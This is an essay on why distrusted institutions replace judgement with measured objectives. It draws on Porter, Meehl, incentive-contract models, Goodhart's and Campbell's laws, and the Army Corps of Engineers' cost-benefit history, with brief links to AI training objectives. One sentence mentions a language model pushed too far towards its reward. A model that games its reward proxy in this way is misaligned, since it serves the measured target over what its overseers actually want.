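# Why distrusted institutions choose measurable objectives, and what this means for the goals given to AI

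## How distrust can produce numbers

An institution can defend a decision by citing the standing of the person who made it, or by showing a calculation that an outsider can repeat. Doctors have mostly relied on standing. A hospital doctor who keeps a patient another night gives a short reason, and the patient, the family and the hospital usually accept it. An accountant who audits a large American company may know the firm as well as the doctor knows the patient, but shareholders get figures in standard categories rather than the accountant's view of whether the business is sound, as the historian of science Theodore Porter points out in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Very few shareholders know how to read those figures.

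The doctor in this contrast has discretion, the freedom to decide a case by judgement instead of by a fixed rule. Discretion usually rests on legitimacy, which an institution has when the people affected accept its right to decide. An institution whose legitimacy is in doubt may have to give up some of its discretion, often by tying its decisions to a measured quantity. Dam builders, insurers, parole boards, school authorities and central banks have all faced pressure to do this. AI developers do something that looks similar when they train a model to raise a score, or judge it by a fixed set of test questions. It may not be the same thing, since a training process needs a number to run at all, whether or not people trust the developer.

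### Porter's thesis

The best-known account of how institutions come to replace judgement with numbers is Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a study of accountants, actuaries and state engineers in Britain, France and the United States. Porter starts with an institution that settles some public matter by the judgement of its own experts. Outsiders with something at stake, such as a rival agency or an industry that stands to lose money, then begin to challenge its decisions. As *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008) puts Porter's point, people who are not experts can hardly tell a valid judgement from a subjective bias, so an honest expert has no easy way to prove that a decision was impartial. The institution therefore adopts explicit rules, usually for producing a number, and invites its critics to check the working.

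Porter calls the result mechanical objectivity, which is knowledge made by following explicit rules, so that it does not depend on who applies them. "Objective" here means the opposite of "subjective", not "true". Two clerks who correctly apply a bad formula will agree and both be wrong. No one fully reaches this ideal. Porter notes that accountants make many quiet judgements behind what looks like routine computation, and it takes other experts to determine when somebody has broken the rules.

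In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead, that their work was an art of interpretation, and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgement than on uniform categories. Regulators feared that without standardisation investors would lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and eventually founded their own standards board, mainly to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from dictating everything to them. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a comparable experience with its dams. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone early in the twentieth century, and the bitter disputes over them began around 1940.

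Porter thinks critics are half right when they describe government by numbers as technocracy, the rule of experts. A profession needs some social power to get others to accept its figures. But he suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. By that definition, a profession is subordinate if it must calculate by rule and may not comment on what its numbers exaggerate or conceal. Economists who do cost-benefit analysis are close to important decisions because everyone assumes that they add nothing of their own. Porter calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". In *Ted's Numbers*, a volume for Porter's retirement, Wise, Morgan and colleagues single out as surprising his claim that modern democracies appeal to numbers because their state bureaucracies are weak. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play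 made a similar argument in 1885. He thought that states with a hereditary aristocracy had little need of statistics because their rulers had learned to govern from childhood, and that statistics helped where people with no practical experience of public affairs could rise to high office.

It is somewhat unclear what the weak official gains. *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* quotes Porter's sentence "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reads this as a point about dodging responsibility, because the administrator can blame the figures. That motive is less flattering than wanting to prove one's fairness. An official who wants to prove fairness should welcome questions about how the number was produced, while one who wants cover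 would prefer that nobody asked.

Porter argues that people in offices and workshops developed quantitative methods for their own problems, and that some of these methods later spread to pure science. This reverses the usual account, in which public bodies and social scientists copied measurement from physics after seeing its success there. Military engineers worked out cost-benefit analysis before academic economists took much part in it. Social and biological researchers adopted statistical tests, which are rules for deciding when a result is too large to put down to chance, before physicists did. These tests entered psychology through educational testing and parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, whose practitioners were so distrusted that they needed any evidence of objectivity they could find. High-energy physicists manage with less such evidence. Jerome Ravetz's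 review *In Numbers We Trust* (1997) picks out Porter's account of them as the most important chapter for working scientists. In that account, the leading researchers depend on a close and discriminating knowledge of one another, and leave much of the rule-bound technical work to lower-status staff.

The comparison with physics is limited evidence for the role of distrust, because psychologists study large numbers of people who differ from one another and would need statistics however much the public trusted them. Porter grants that they had good scientific reasons for using statistics. Distrust better explains why they insisted on a single procedure. Statisticians themselves never agreed on one. R. A. Fisher's methods competed with those of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, and the disputes were often vehement. In textbooks for their own students, psychologists and sociologists blended the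 schools, presented the blend simply as "statistics", and treated any departure from it as sloppy or dishonest. That behaviour makes more sense in a field whose members distrust each other than in one searching for the best method.

### Why a fixed rule can beat a duty to be fair

The American Psychological Association's 1974 publication manual told researchers to treat a significance test like an income tax return: "Take what's coming to you, but no more." Porter takes the comparison seriously, and his discussion of tax is his clearest example of a rule that gets chosen even though it isn't especially wise.

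Suppose a state scrapped its tax code and asked all citizens to contribute their fair share. Most would find reasons to pay less, such as their hardships or the unpaid ways they already served society. Suppose instead that the state appointed experts to examine each household and decide what it owed. Porter allows that these "accountant-kings" might do a better job than the rules. But the administration would be enormous, some districts would soon be paying more than others, and taxpayers would begin to suspect abuse of power without any way to find out whether they were right.

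The detailed tax code survives, though nobody believes that it is perfectly just or maximises anyone's welfare, because the state does not trust citizens to assess their own taxes and citizens do not trust officials to do it for them. Each side can hold the other to the written rules. But the rules are never settled, because tax accountants find loopholes and stretch them, the authorities issue new regulations to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new regulations.

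Porter made a related argument about welfare payments in a conversation with Florin, published in the magazine *Triple Canopy*. He conceded that rules written by people who could not foresee one's situation are maddening, but he argued that letting a few people hand out benefits according to their own sense of need is worse in one respect. Those people will tend to notice the suffering of people near to them, and anyone they see as different will do badly, even without ill will or self-dealing. Porter still thought that professional discretion could temper the rules. In both examples, the case for rules depends on comparing them with the discretion actually available, which may be much worse than discretion at its best.

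### Other reasons to count

Distrust is one of several explanations for why institutions choose measurable objectives. It fits many cases easily, because almost every institution has critics and a historian who looks for distrust will find it. Three other explanations deserve serious consideration.

Formulas may simply produce better decisions than specialists do. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in 1954, and most of the evidence since then has supported him. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews two large compilations of studies that compare mechanical rules with specialists' judgement. In the first, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, the rule was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of 136 predictions, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the specialists were clearly better in fewer than 6%.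 In the second, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, statistical methods did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and worse in 10%. In 1952, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered specialists' long-standing objection that every case is unique. He argued that if patients differed too much for a statistician to count anything, a doctor's own experience of past patients would be useless too.

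Recht also shows why the result is close to inevitable once people agree on how to keep score. Take everyone who has the same recorded facts, and suppose that a share *q* of them later relapse. The rules of the contest require one forecast, *p*, for the whole group. Score each forecast by its squared distance from what happened, counting a relapse as 1 and no relapse as 0, so that lower is better. The group's average score is

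*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

No forecast can change the last term. The other term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's rate. If 30% relapse, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Nobody knows *q* in advance, but if the future resembles the past, a table of past rates estimates it well, and a specialist who departs from the table will on average score worse. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way the choice of score settles the best way to decide.

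A specialist might beat the table by using facts it lacks. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a human might notice the leg, but he asked for a count of how often such hunches turn out right, which subjects the specialist to the same kind of scoring. Recht stresses that Meehl's argument holds only when questions have a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and success is measured as an average. Someone has to accept those terms first, and experts with enough standing can refuse. Clinicians met Meehl's book with persistent, angry disbelief, and seventy years of evidence against them have not ended the argument. This suggests that accuracy alone is not enough to make an institution adopt a formula.

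If institutions adopted formulas in order to predict better, they should do so after tests showed that the formulas worked, whether or not anyone was attacking the institutions, and they should retune or drop formulas that stopped working. Technology companies do this, constantly retraining their prediction systems as the old ones become less accurate. Some medical risk assessments, by contrast, stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years. Neglect could explain that as well as distrust could, so it is only weak evidence for Porter's view. Rules that bind their users before the evidence is in are stronger evidence. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025) describes the randomised clinical trial as mainly a device for regulating which drugs reach the market, with procedures that the regulator and the company settle before anyone collects data. A regulator has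 more need to fix these procedures in advance if it suspects that the company would otherwise choose a flattering test than if it only wants the best estimate.

Large organisations also have to coordinate people who never meet. Florin and Porter discuss the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of eighteenth-century French navigators, who brought home maps, drawings and tide readings so that officials in Paris could combine them and act on places they had never seen. Numbers are easy to send and add together, unlike a local expert's feel for the situation. Porter does not deny this, since he calls quantification a "technology of distance". Coordination also does not require suspicion. When physicists argued in the late nineteenth century over the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, national industries had a lot at stake, but everyone involved assumed there had to be a common unit.

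If an organisation adopts numbers to coordinate its work, their use should spread as it grows and adds sites, even in calm times and among people on good terms. The organisation can also keep the numbers in its internal files and let a trusted local manager override them. An institution that adopts numbers because it is distrusted publishes its method, and its critics want to abolish such overrides.

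The remaining rival explanation is that the central state takes the initiative. James Scott, a political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments imposed permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers so that they could tax, conscript and police populations they had known little about. He called the result legibility. An outsider can easily read, compare and check a legible population, school or company. Alain Desrosières, an administrator at the French statistical office who became its leading historian, showed in *The Politics of Large Numbers* how much work states put into making unlike things countable as the same. The sociologist Nikolas Rose describes the modern form in *Governing by Numbers*. Central government uses complicated formulas to divide grants among local authorities and health agencies, and a political choice about who gets what comes to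 look technical. Mennicken and Salais find the same practice across public administration in *The New Politics of Numbers*, including in performance measures, ratings and rankings.

Control and distrust are hard to separate, since a ministry that demands figures from its schools presumably distrusts them. It is more useful to ask whose discretion shrinks. In Porter's central cases, the institution that produces the number limits its own discretion to satisfy critics at least as strong as it is. In Scott's, the centre limits the discretion of people below it and keeps its own. An episode from Florin and Porter fits Scott's pattern. In 1867 the inspector-general of French asylums published tables meant to standardise medical statistics across the country. Some asylum doctors objected that their institutions and categories were too different to merge. Nothing in the episode suggests that a suspicious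 public had asked for the tables. Mental testing in American schools is a mixed case because, as Porter observes, it strengthened principals against teachers and also reassured parents who suspected that a school had misjudged their child.

### What to ask of each case

The best evidence that distrust produced a rule would show that the attack on a profession came before the rule, and that a similar profession which outsiders still trusted kept its discretion. British actuaries kept both trust and discretion in the Victorian period when, in Ravetz's summary, they deflected government attempts to standardise insurance accounts. Such closely matched professions are rarely available for comparison, so it helps to ask the same few questions about each case.

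Explaining how distrust produced a number requires knowing who distrusted whom, and "the public" is seldom specific enough. A rival agency, a court and a frightened investor want different kinds of proof, and the number tends to suit whichever of them could do the most damage. It also matters which judgement the number replaced, because a formula may determine a whole decision or only one input to it, and officials sometimes shift their discretion to matters that nobody is checking.

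It therefore matters who computes the number. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Mary Poovey. Double-entry bookkeeping has strict rules for every step except the first, when the merchant decides what the stock is worth, and the strictness of the later steps makes that first guess seem more credible. Similarly, a 1948 cost-benefit analysis put the recreational value of a park visit at 12.5 cents per visitor per day. That figure was somebody's opinion about the worth of natural beauty, though anyone could check the sums that followed from it.

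A proxy is a measured quantity used in place of a goal that is harder to measure, as when people who want to be healthy watch their weight. Nguyen points out that weight can be the wrong choice of proxy even if the scales are perfectly accurate. The gap between a proxy and its goal is tolerable while the proxy only informs a decision, but it becomes more dangerous when rewards depend on the proxy. Porter told Florin in their conversation that a decent indicator will often perform terribly once people gain by conforming to it.

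Finally, the gains and losses from using a number should be assessed by comparing it with the judgement it actually replaced. A crude formula can be better than a corrupt official but worse than a careful one. The formula was adopted because outsiders could not tell these officials apart, so they often have trouble knowing which kind it replaced.

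## What a measured target does to effort: a worked model

Economists have studied the choice between judgement and numbers in models simple enough to solve, with one employer and one worker. The employer can pay for good work as she sees it, or pay for something a court could count. One model from the early 1990s shows why she may have to pay for what can be counted even though her judgement is better. Another shows how this affects the worker's effort.

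### When a promise to judge fairly is believable

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, start from the fact that much valuable work is too subtle to prove in court. A supervisor can see that someone was cooperative and dependable, and the firm can promise a bonus for it. But once the worker has done the job, the firm would save money by claiming the work was poor, and the worker could not sue. A sensible worker therefore believes the promise only if breaking it would cost the firm at least as much as the bonus.

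A firm that breaks its promise loses the worker's trust. Suppose the bonus is 30, and the relationship brings the firm a profit of 5 a year after all wages and bonuses. A firm that cheats keeps 30 now and loses 5 in every later year. If the firm discounts future money at an annual rate *r*, a profit of 5 a year, starting next year, is worth 5/*r* today. At a rate of 10% that is 50, which is more than 30, so the firm will pay and the worker can rely on it. At 25% it is only 20, so the firm would keep the bonus. The worker expects this and makes no extra effort, and the two fall back on a proxy that a court can check, such as the number of items produced. The firm would break its promise at any rate above 5/30, or about 17%.

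The firm has less to lose at a discount rate of 25% than at 10%, though it is just as honest and perceptive. The discount rate reflects the risk that the relationship will end as well as impatience, because a relationship that might end is worth less. By Baker and colleagues' formula, a firm with a 10% rate and a 12% chance each year that the relationship ends behaves as if its rate were (0.10 + 0.12)/(1 − 0.12), or 25%. An official who may lose office next year probably has the same trouble promising fair treatment.

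A firm can also offer a smaller bonus, which it is less tempted to withhold. In the paper's numerical example, a firm with a 5% discount rate can credibly offer the bonus that produces the ideal amount of effort. At 7% it can credibly offer about 89% of that bonus, and at 10% workers would not believe a promise of any bonus.

So far the model has assumed that the firm has nothing to fall back on after cheating. If a contract based only on the proxy would bring in 1 a year, cheating costs the firm 4 a year rather than 5. At a 10% rate that loss is worth 40, so the firm still keeps its promise of 30. But if the proxy improves and the contract based on it would bring in 3 a year, cheating costs only 2 a year, worth 20, and the promise is no longer credible. The firm used to make 5 a year and now makes 3, because the measure got better. (In the full model it would first try a smaller bonus.)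 Baker and colleagues show that a proxy close enough to perfect always rules out promises of this kind. Little is lost in that case, because the proxy is nearly as good as judgement, but the firm does lose when the proxy is good enough to fall back on and still much worse than judgement.

A very crude proxy can have the opposite effect. If no contract based on it alone would make money, a firm that breaks its promise still ends up with nothing. But adding a small payment for the proxy to the promised bonus may raise the value of the relationship from 5 to 8 a year. At the 25% rate, 8 a year is worth 32, so the firm would now keep a promise of 30 that it would have broken before. Baker and colleagues see something like this at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a yearly bonus that depended on their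 supervisors' ratings. The bonuses came to about twice the company's after-tax income, so the company had a strong temptation not to pay them, but it also risked losing unusually productive workers.

Their other cases are only illustrations. One is a composite law firm that the consultant David Maister wrote up for teaching. Its three founders divided the profits as they saw fit, and could usually persuade a partner who felt cheated to accept the split. After they retired and the firm grew, partners doubted that an elected committee knew enough to judge them, and the firm began to use data such as billable hours and fees collected. The committee would not say how much each figure counted because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula. The partners kept complaining that the system was not objective enough.

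This is close to Porter's account, but the distrust in the main model is narrower. Both sides can see how good the work was, and the worker fears only that the firm will deny it. Porter's outsiders can't see that much. Baker and colleagues do consider inaccurate assessments, and find that firms should then rely on them less, but they leave to later research the case where only the supervisor sees the work and may show favouritism. Their model does show that people can have good reason to use a number that everyone involved knows is a worse guide than judgment. Even so, *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts*, a 2003 study by Murphy and Oyer, found that nearly two-thirds of the companies in its sample based bonuses partly on subjective assessments.

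### When a bonus draws effort away

Many workers get a fixed wage even though their employers could measure part of what they do quite well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains this by the fact that most jobs contain several tasks. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also influences which task they work on.

Suppose a worker spends *x* hours making goods, which the employer can count, and *z* hours looking after the machines, which nobody can measure. The value of the work is √(*xz*), so each task is worthless without the other. On a fixed wage, the worker willingly works ten hours, doesn't mind how they are divided, and splits them evenly because the employer asks. The value is √(5 × 5) = 5. The employer then adds a bonus for each hour spent on *x*. The worker now works twelve hours and spends them all on *x*, because any hour spent on *z* would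 forfeit some bonus. The employer pays more than before, but the value of the work falls to √(12 × 0) = 0.

The employer in this example already measures *x* perfectly, so a more accurate measure would not help. A smaller bonus would not help either, since even a tiny one makes *x* pay better than *z*. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no incentives, even if the contractor does not mind risk. They suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts seldom include incentives to finish on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do include them, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that it is also plausible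 that remodelling contracts lack these incentives because homeowners keep changing the design, which would soon make a deadline meaningless.

The result depends on a few assumptions. If the value were *x* + *z*, the employer could do without *z*, and the bonus would raise the value from 10 to 12. If the worker did nothing without a bonus, the fixed wage would also produce 0, so the bonus would do no harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people like working up to a point and need incentives only beyond it.

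The most important assumption is that the tasks compete for the same hours. Suppose instead that the worker makes goods for five hours in the morning, and the machines are free for maintenance only during five hours in the afternoon. With a bonus on *x*, the worker starts two hours earlier and still spends the afternoon on maintenance. The value rises from 5 to √(7 × 5), or about 5.9. The bonus is worth offering if the extra 0.9 outweighs the two extra hours of work.

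Most jobs fall somewhere between these cases. When the employer measures *x* exactly, cannot measure *z* at all, and wants some of both, the best bonus for an hour of *x* is

*B*ₓ − *k* *B*_z,

where *B*ₓ is the value of one more hour on *x*, *B*_z is the value of one more hour on *z*, and *k* is the number of hours of *z* that the worker drops for each hour added to *x*. Say that an hour of *x* is worth 10 and an hour of *z* is worth 8. If the tasks do not compete, *k* is 0 and the bonus should be the full 10. If each extra hour of *x* displaces half an hour of *z*, the bonus should be 6, and if it displaces a whole hour, only 2. If an hour of *z* were worth 12, the last case would give −2, and the employer should charge the worker for doing *x*. Sometimes doing one task makes the other easier. Then *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10. Errors in measuring *x* call for a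 weaker incentive, because workers dislike pay that depends on luck and want compensation for it.

An employer can also redesign the job. Two workers who each split ten hours evenly between *x* and *z* together produce √(10 × 10) = 10. If one works twelve hours on *x* only, with a bonus, and the other works ten hours on *z* only, on a fixed wage, they produce √(12 × 10), or about 11. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, but they admit that some tasks cannot be separated, since a worker can always save time on an item by taking less care over it.

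An employer who can neither measure a task nor separate it from other tasks can still forbid whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret much of the rigidity of bureaucracy this way, including small rules such as a ban on personal phone calls. This matters for the claim that distrust by outsiders leads to rules, because an office whose work is hard to measure may limit its staff's discretion even if no outsider has ever complained about it. Such rules, however, restrict what staff do without setting them a number to reach.

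The evidence for the model is indirect. Anderson and Schmittlein studied electronics companies that chose between employing their own salespeople and using independent agents, who typically work on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each person sold. That fits the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two different explanations for it. First, independent agents keep the benefit of their customers' goodwill, so they would spend too much time on it without a strong commission. But relying on commission is risky for agents when sales are hard to measure. An employee's goodwill belongs to the firm, so the firm can pay a fixed wage instead. Second, an employer may find it easier to stop an employee from selling other firms' products.

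### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who worry about measured targets usually cite one of two laws from the 1970s, both older than these models. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated his at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. To control inflation, central banks were looking for something that moved with it and was easier to manage. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that he had worked on the British estimates himself, and that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. The same thing happened in most developed countries, and the measure the central bank had chosen almost always broke down worst. His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018) says that any pattern economists have observed in past data "will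 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the law as a joke, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The British episode did not require anyone to try to fool the Bank. In 1971 the Bank replaced direct limits on lending with a system based on interest rates, partly because of Goodhart's results. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it. This raised the Bank's preferred measure without anyone spending more. Goodhart thinks such competition explains a large part of the breakdown, though critics blamed loose monetary policy. The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities.

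The psychologist Donald Campbell stated his law while writing about American social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of both effects is the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police solve. Police could falsify the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. They could also raise it by persuading a burglar caught in the act to confess to other unsolved burglaries in return for a lighter sentence, which made sentencing less just. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but called it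 "predominantly anecdotal".

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains how a target can do damage even when everyone reports honestly. Campbell describes Soviet factories that made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set them by number. The factories may have reported both figures correctly. But nobody measured whether customers could use the nails, and making useful ones would have taken up machines the factories needed to meet their targets. Campbell also describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

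Unlike either law, the model also predicts when a target will do the most damage, namely when the unmeasured work is essential, competes with the measured work, and would get done without the incentive. These conditions are a useful check on any claim that a target has backfired, such as that a school teaches to the test or that training has pushed a language model too far towards its reward. The model fits Goodhart's own case less well, since no one was paying banks or their customers to raise the money supply. In that case, a relationship observed under one set of rules did not hold after the rules changed.

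Campbell also noticed that people in Chicago suspected the vote count and trusted the census, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so there had been little reason to tamper with it. When a distrusted institution adopts a trusted number to settle disputes, it gives people a reason to tamper with that number.

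## Dams and cost-benefit analysis in the US Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers serves the army and also builds dams, levees and shipping channels for civilian use. Before it recommends most of these projects to Congress, it has to show by cost-benefit analysis that they are worth the money. Its staff put a money value on the benefits they expect from a project, such as crops and houses saved from floods, and the project passes if the total divided by the cost is above 1.

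Cost-benefit analysis is much older than the Corps's use of it. Porter finds that governments were defending public works by comparing costs with benefits as early as the seventeenth century, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences traces the method to the French engineer Jules Dupuit in 1844. But nobody made the comparison routinely until the twentieth century. Until then the Corps worked within a system of patronage. The members of Congress on the committees overseeing it wanted projects for their own districts, so they seldom looked closely at its calculations.

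### The test of 1936

In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study all the major American river basins for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps relied on some counting of benefits and costs in these studies to discipline its growing programme. It did so before any law required it and before bitter disputes over its figures began around 1940. This early counting looks more like a way for a large organisation to sort its work than a defence against critics.

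Under the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress could authorise a flood-control project only if the Corps found that the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. Within a few years, similar requirements covered navigation and irrigation. Porter, quoted by the National Academies, called the Act an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits". A member who would always vote for a dam at home could still see the value of a rule against the worst dams elsewhere. The Act therefore partly reflected Congress's distrust of itself. The rule was mild, because the Corps still estimated the costs and benefits and the Act did not specify a method.

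The Depression-era laws also greatly increased building, which brought stronger opposition. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism. They argued that the Corps had exaggerated the benefits because it ignored technical details such as how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with canals for freight, said sheltered bureaucrats did not understand what shippers needed. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had previously been friendly. They made the Corps explain how it drew its samples, how much freight it expected on a waterway, what shippers would save by using it, and what interest rate it had assumed.

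By Porter's account, these opponents won few disputes, but their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion. They had a commercial interest in finding errors and could pay experts to look for them. The Corps had to spell out its methods mainly because these opponents argued from the standard set by the 1936 Act.

### The Kings River

Other government agencies did the Corps more harm than the companies did. In principle, the Corps handled navigation and flood control, while the Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, built irrigation dams in the dry West. A dam at Pine Flat on the Kings River, in California's Central Valley, would do both jobs by holding back floods and releasing the water when farmers needed it.

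In 1940, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation sent Congress separate proposals for similar dams. The Corps valued the irrigation benefits at $995,000 a year and the Bureau at $1,255,000, about a quarter more. Yet each agency predicted that irrigation and flood control would bring roughly equal benefits. This history appears in *United States of America v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* (1976), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling in a later dispute over the water.

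President Franklin Roosevelt concluded that the project was mainly for irrigation and backed the Bureau. In May 1941 he proposed a general rule, which Porter says the administration invented for the occasion, that the agency with the dominant interest in a project should build it. The Corps would build dams that were mostly for flood control, and the Bureau would build those mostly for irrigation. The calculation used to judge whether a dam was worth building would now also determine which agency built it. Since the two kinds of benefit were almost equal for this project, a modest change in either estimate could change which agency built the dam.

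Local landowners cared about the answer because, under reclamation law, nobody could receive project water for more than 160 acres unless they agreed to sell the excess land at a price that excluded any value the project had added. In the Tulare Lake Basin, at the lower end of the river's service area, one company owned more than 60,000 acres. The Roosevelt administration wanted to spread the federal subsidy among family farms. The local water users were willing to pay for irrigation but did not want the acreage limit, and at one point they said they would rather have no dam than one built by the Bureau. Landowners used Roosevelt's own test to argue that the dominant purpose was flood control.

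The two sides disagreed about who should gain from the dam. The cost-benefit standard could not settle this because it counted benefits equally no matter who received them, so a dollar's worth of extra cotton counted the same on an enormous estate as on a family farm. Much of their argument was nonetheless about which gains were larger.

Congress gave the dam to the Corps in 1944, after the senator managing the bill said the testimony showed that flood control predominated. Congress also applied reclamation law to the irrigation water. By 1948 the Corps had more than tripled its estimate of irrigation benefits, to $3,382,000 a year, and revised its flood-control estimate to $2,126,000. Under Roosevelt's rule, the dam would have gone to the Bureau on the new figures. In *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* (1972), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California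 still wrote that studies had shown greater benefits from flood control than from irrigation. The appeals court reversed that ruling four years later, citing the 1948 figures.

Porter blames the trouble on the agencies' separate methods, which he says inevitably gave contradictory results. The 1940 reports suggest that the methods were only part of the problem. The reports differed over the value of irrigation but agreed on the balance between irrigation and flood control, which Roosevelt's rule depended on. The sharper contradictions came after people could use the results to win a dam and the land law they wanted, much as Campbell's law would predict.

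The fight lasted more than a decade and damaged both agencies. One interviewee in the Corps' oral history collection, *Water Resources People and Issues*, recalled that the fight made people see "just two bureaucracies fighting" and dismiss all such projects as pork barrel, or spending meant to please voters at home.

### Uniform methods and the arrival of economists

The Corps, the Bureau and the Department of Agriculture, which had its own programmes to control run-off from farmland, tried to end such feuds by agreeing on how to count costs and benefits. When negotiation failed to produce uniform methods, the agencies had to justify their makeshift techniques by economic principles, which had the advantage of belonging to no agency. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* treats the conflict among the agencies as the crucial development, more important than the attacks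 by utilities and railroads.

In 1950 a federal report called *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, soon known as the Green Book, set out common methods. Agencies could ignore it until the end of 1952, when the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, issued Circular A-47. The circular made the guidelines mandatory within the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016). The agencies also began to hire academic economists, because each agency could still apply the written methods differently.

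The Corps gave up some of its independence and its traditional ways of planning under pressure from companies that stood to lose business, agencies that wanted the same dams, and a budget office whose job was to watch spending. The general public contributed little to this pressure.

### The French engineers

French state engineers had calculated the benefits of public works a century earlier without committing to a uniform procedure. Dupuit belonged to the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the elite body that planned France's roads, bridges and canals. He argued that a bridge is worth what people would pay to use it rather than go without, which may be far more than the tolls they pay. Economists still value most benefits this way. In *Trust in Numbers*, Porter writes that the French engineers' training and prestige made them secure enough to use such calculations as an aid to their own judgement.

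The American engineers began from much the same tradition as the French. The National Academies' *Trends and Milestones in Corps History* notes that many of the Corps's first engineering methods drew on theories developed in France. A difference in mathematical skill is therefore a poor explanation for the stricter American rules. Porter argues that the rules were stricter because the Americans were politically exposed. The French engineers were unlikely to lose a bridge because a rival ministry had recalculated its benefits, and they did not have to persuade a committee of legislators to approve each project.

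The two countries differed in so many other ways that this comparison cannot prove the point. It does show that an institution can calculate a great deal and still keep its discretion, so using numbers is not by itself a sign of weakness. A better sign of weakness is that outsiders can dictate how the institution calculates.

### How much the interest rate decides

Even under uniform methods, someone has to choose the discount rate, the annual rate at which an analyst marks down future benefits. Most of a dam's costs come at the start and its benefits arrive over decades, so the choice of rate greatly affects the result of the analysis.

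Suppose a dam costs 100 today and returns 5 a year for 50 years. At a discount rate *r*, the benefits are worth

5/(1 + *r*) + 5/(1 + *r*)² + … + 5/(1 + *r*)⁵⁰ = 5 × [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻⁵⁰]/*r*.

At a 3% discount rate, the benefits are worth about 129 today, so the benefit-cost ratio is 1.29 and the dam passes. At 6% they are worth about 79, so the ratio is 0.79 and the same dam fails. The benefit in the fiftieth year is worth 1.14 today at 3% but only 0.27 at 6%. The dam breaks even at about 4.4%.

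Federal rates have been both above and below that line. The table applies some of the rates from the Congressional Research Service's history to the same imaginary dam.

| Rate | Where the government used it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Water planning, 1957 | 1.42 |
| 3.25% | Water planning, 1968 | 1.23 |
| 4.625% | Water planning, 1969 | 0.97 |
| 5.625% | Water planning, 1974 | 0.83 |
| 3.125% | Water planning, 2016 | 1.26 |
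| 7% | President's budget requests, 2016 | 0.69 |

The dam would have passed the cost-benefit test in 1968 but failed it in 1969. Between those years the Water Resources Council, a federal body, stopped using the interest rate printed on long-term Treasury bonds and began using their yield, which reflects what investors currently pay for them. The yield is arguably a better measure of the government's borrowing costs. But the switch changed the dam's ratio of benefits to costs as much as a large error in forecasting floods would have, and few people outside the field could have followed it.

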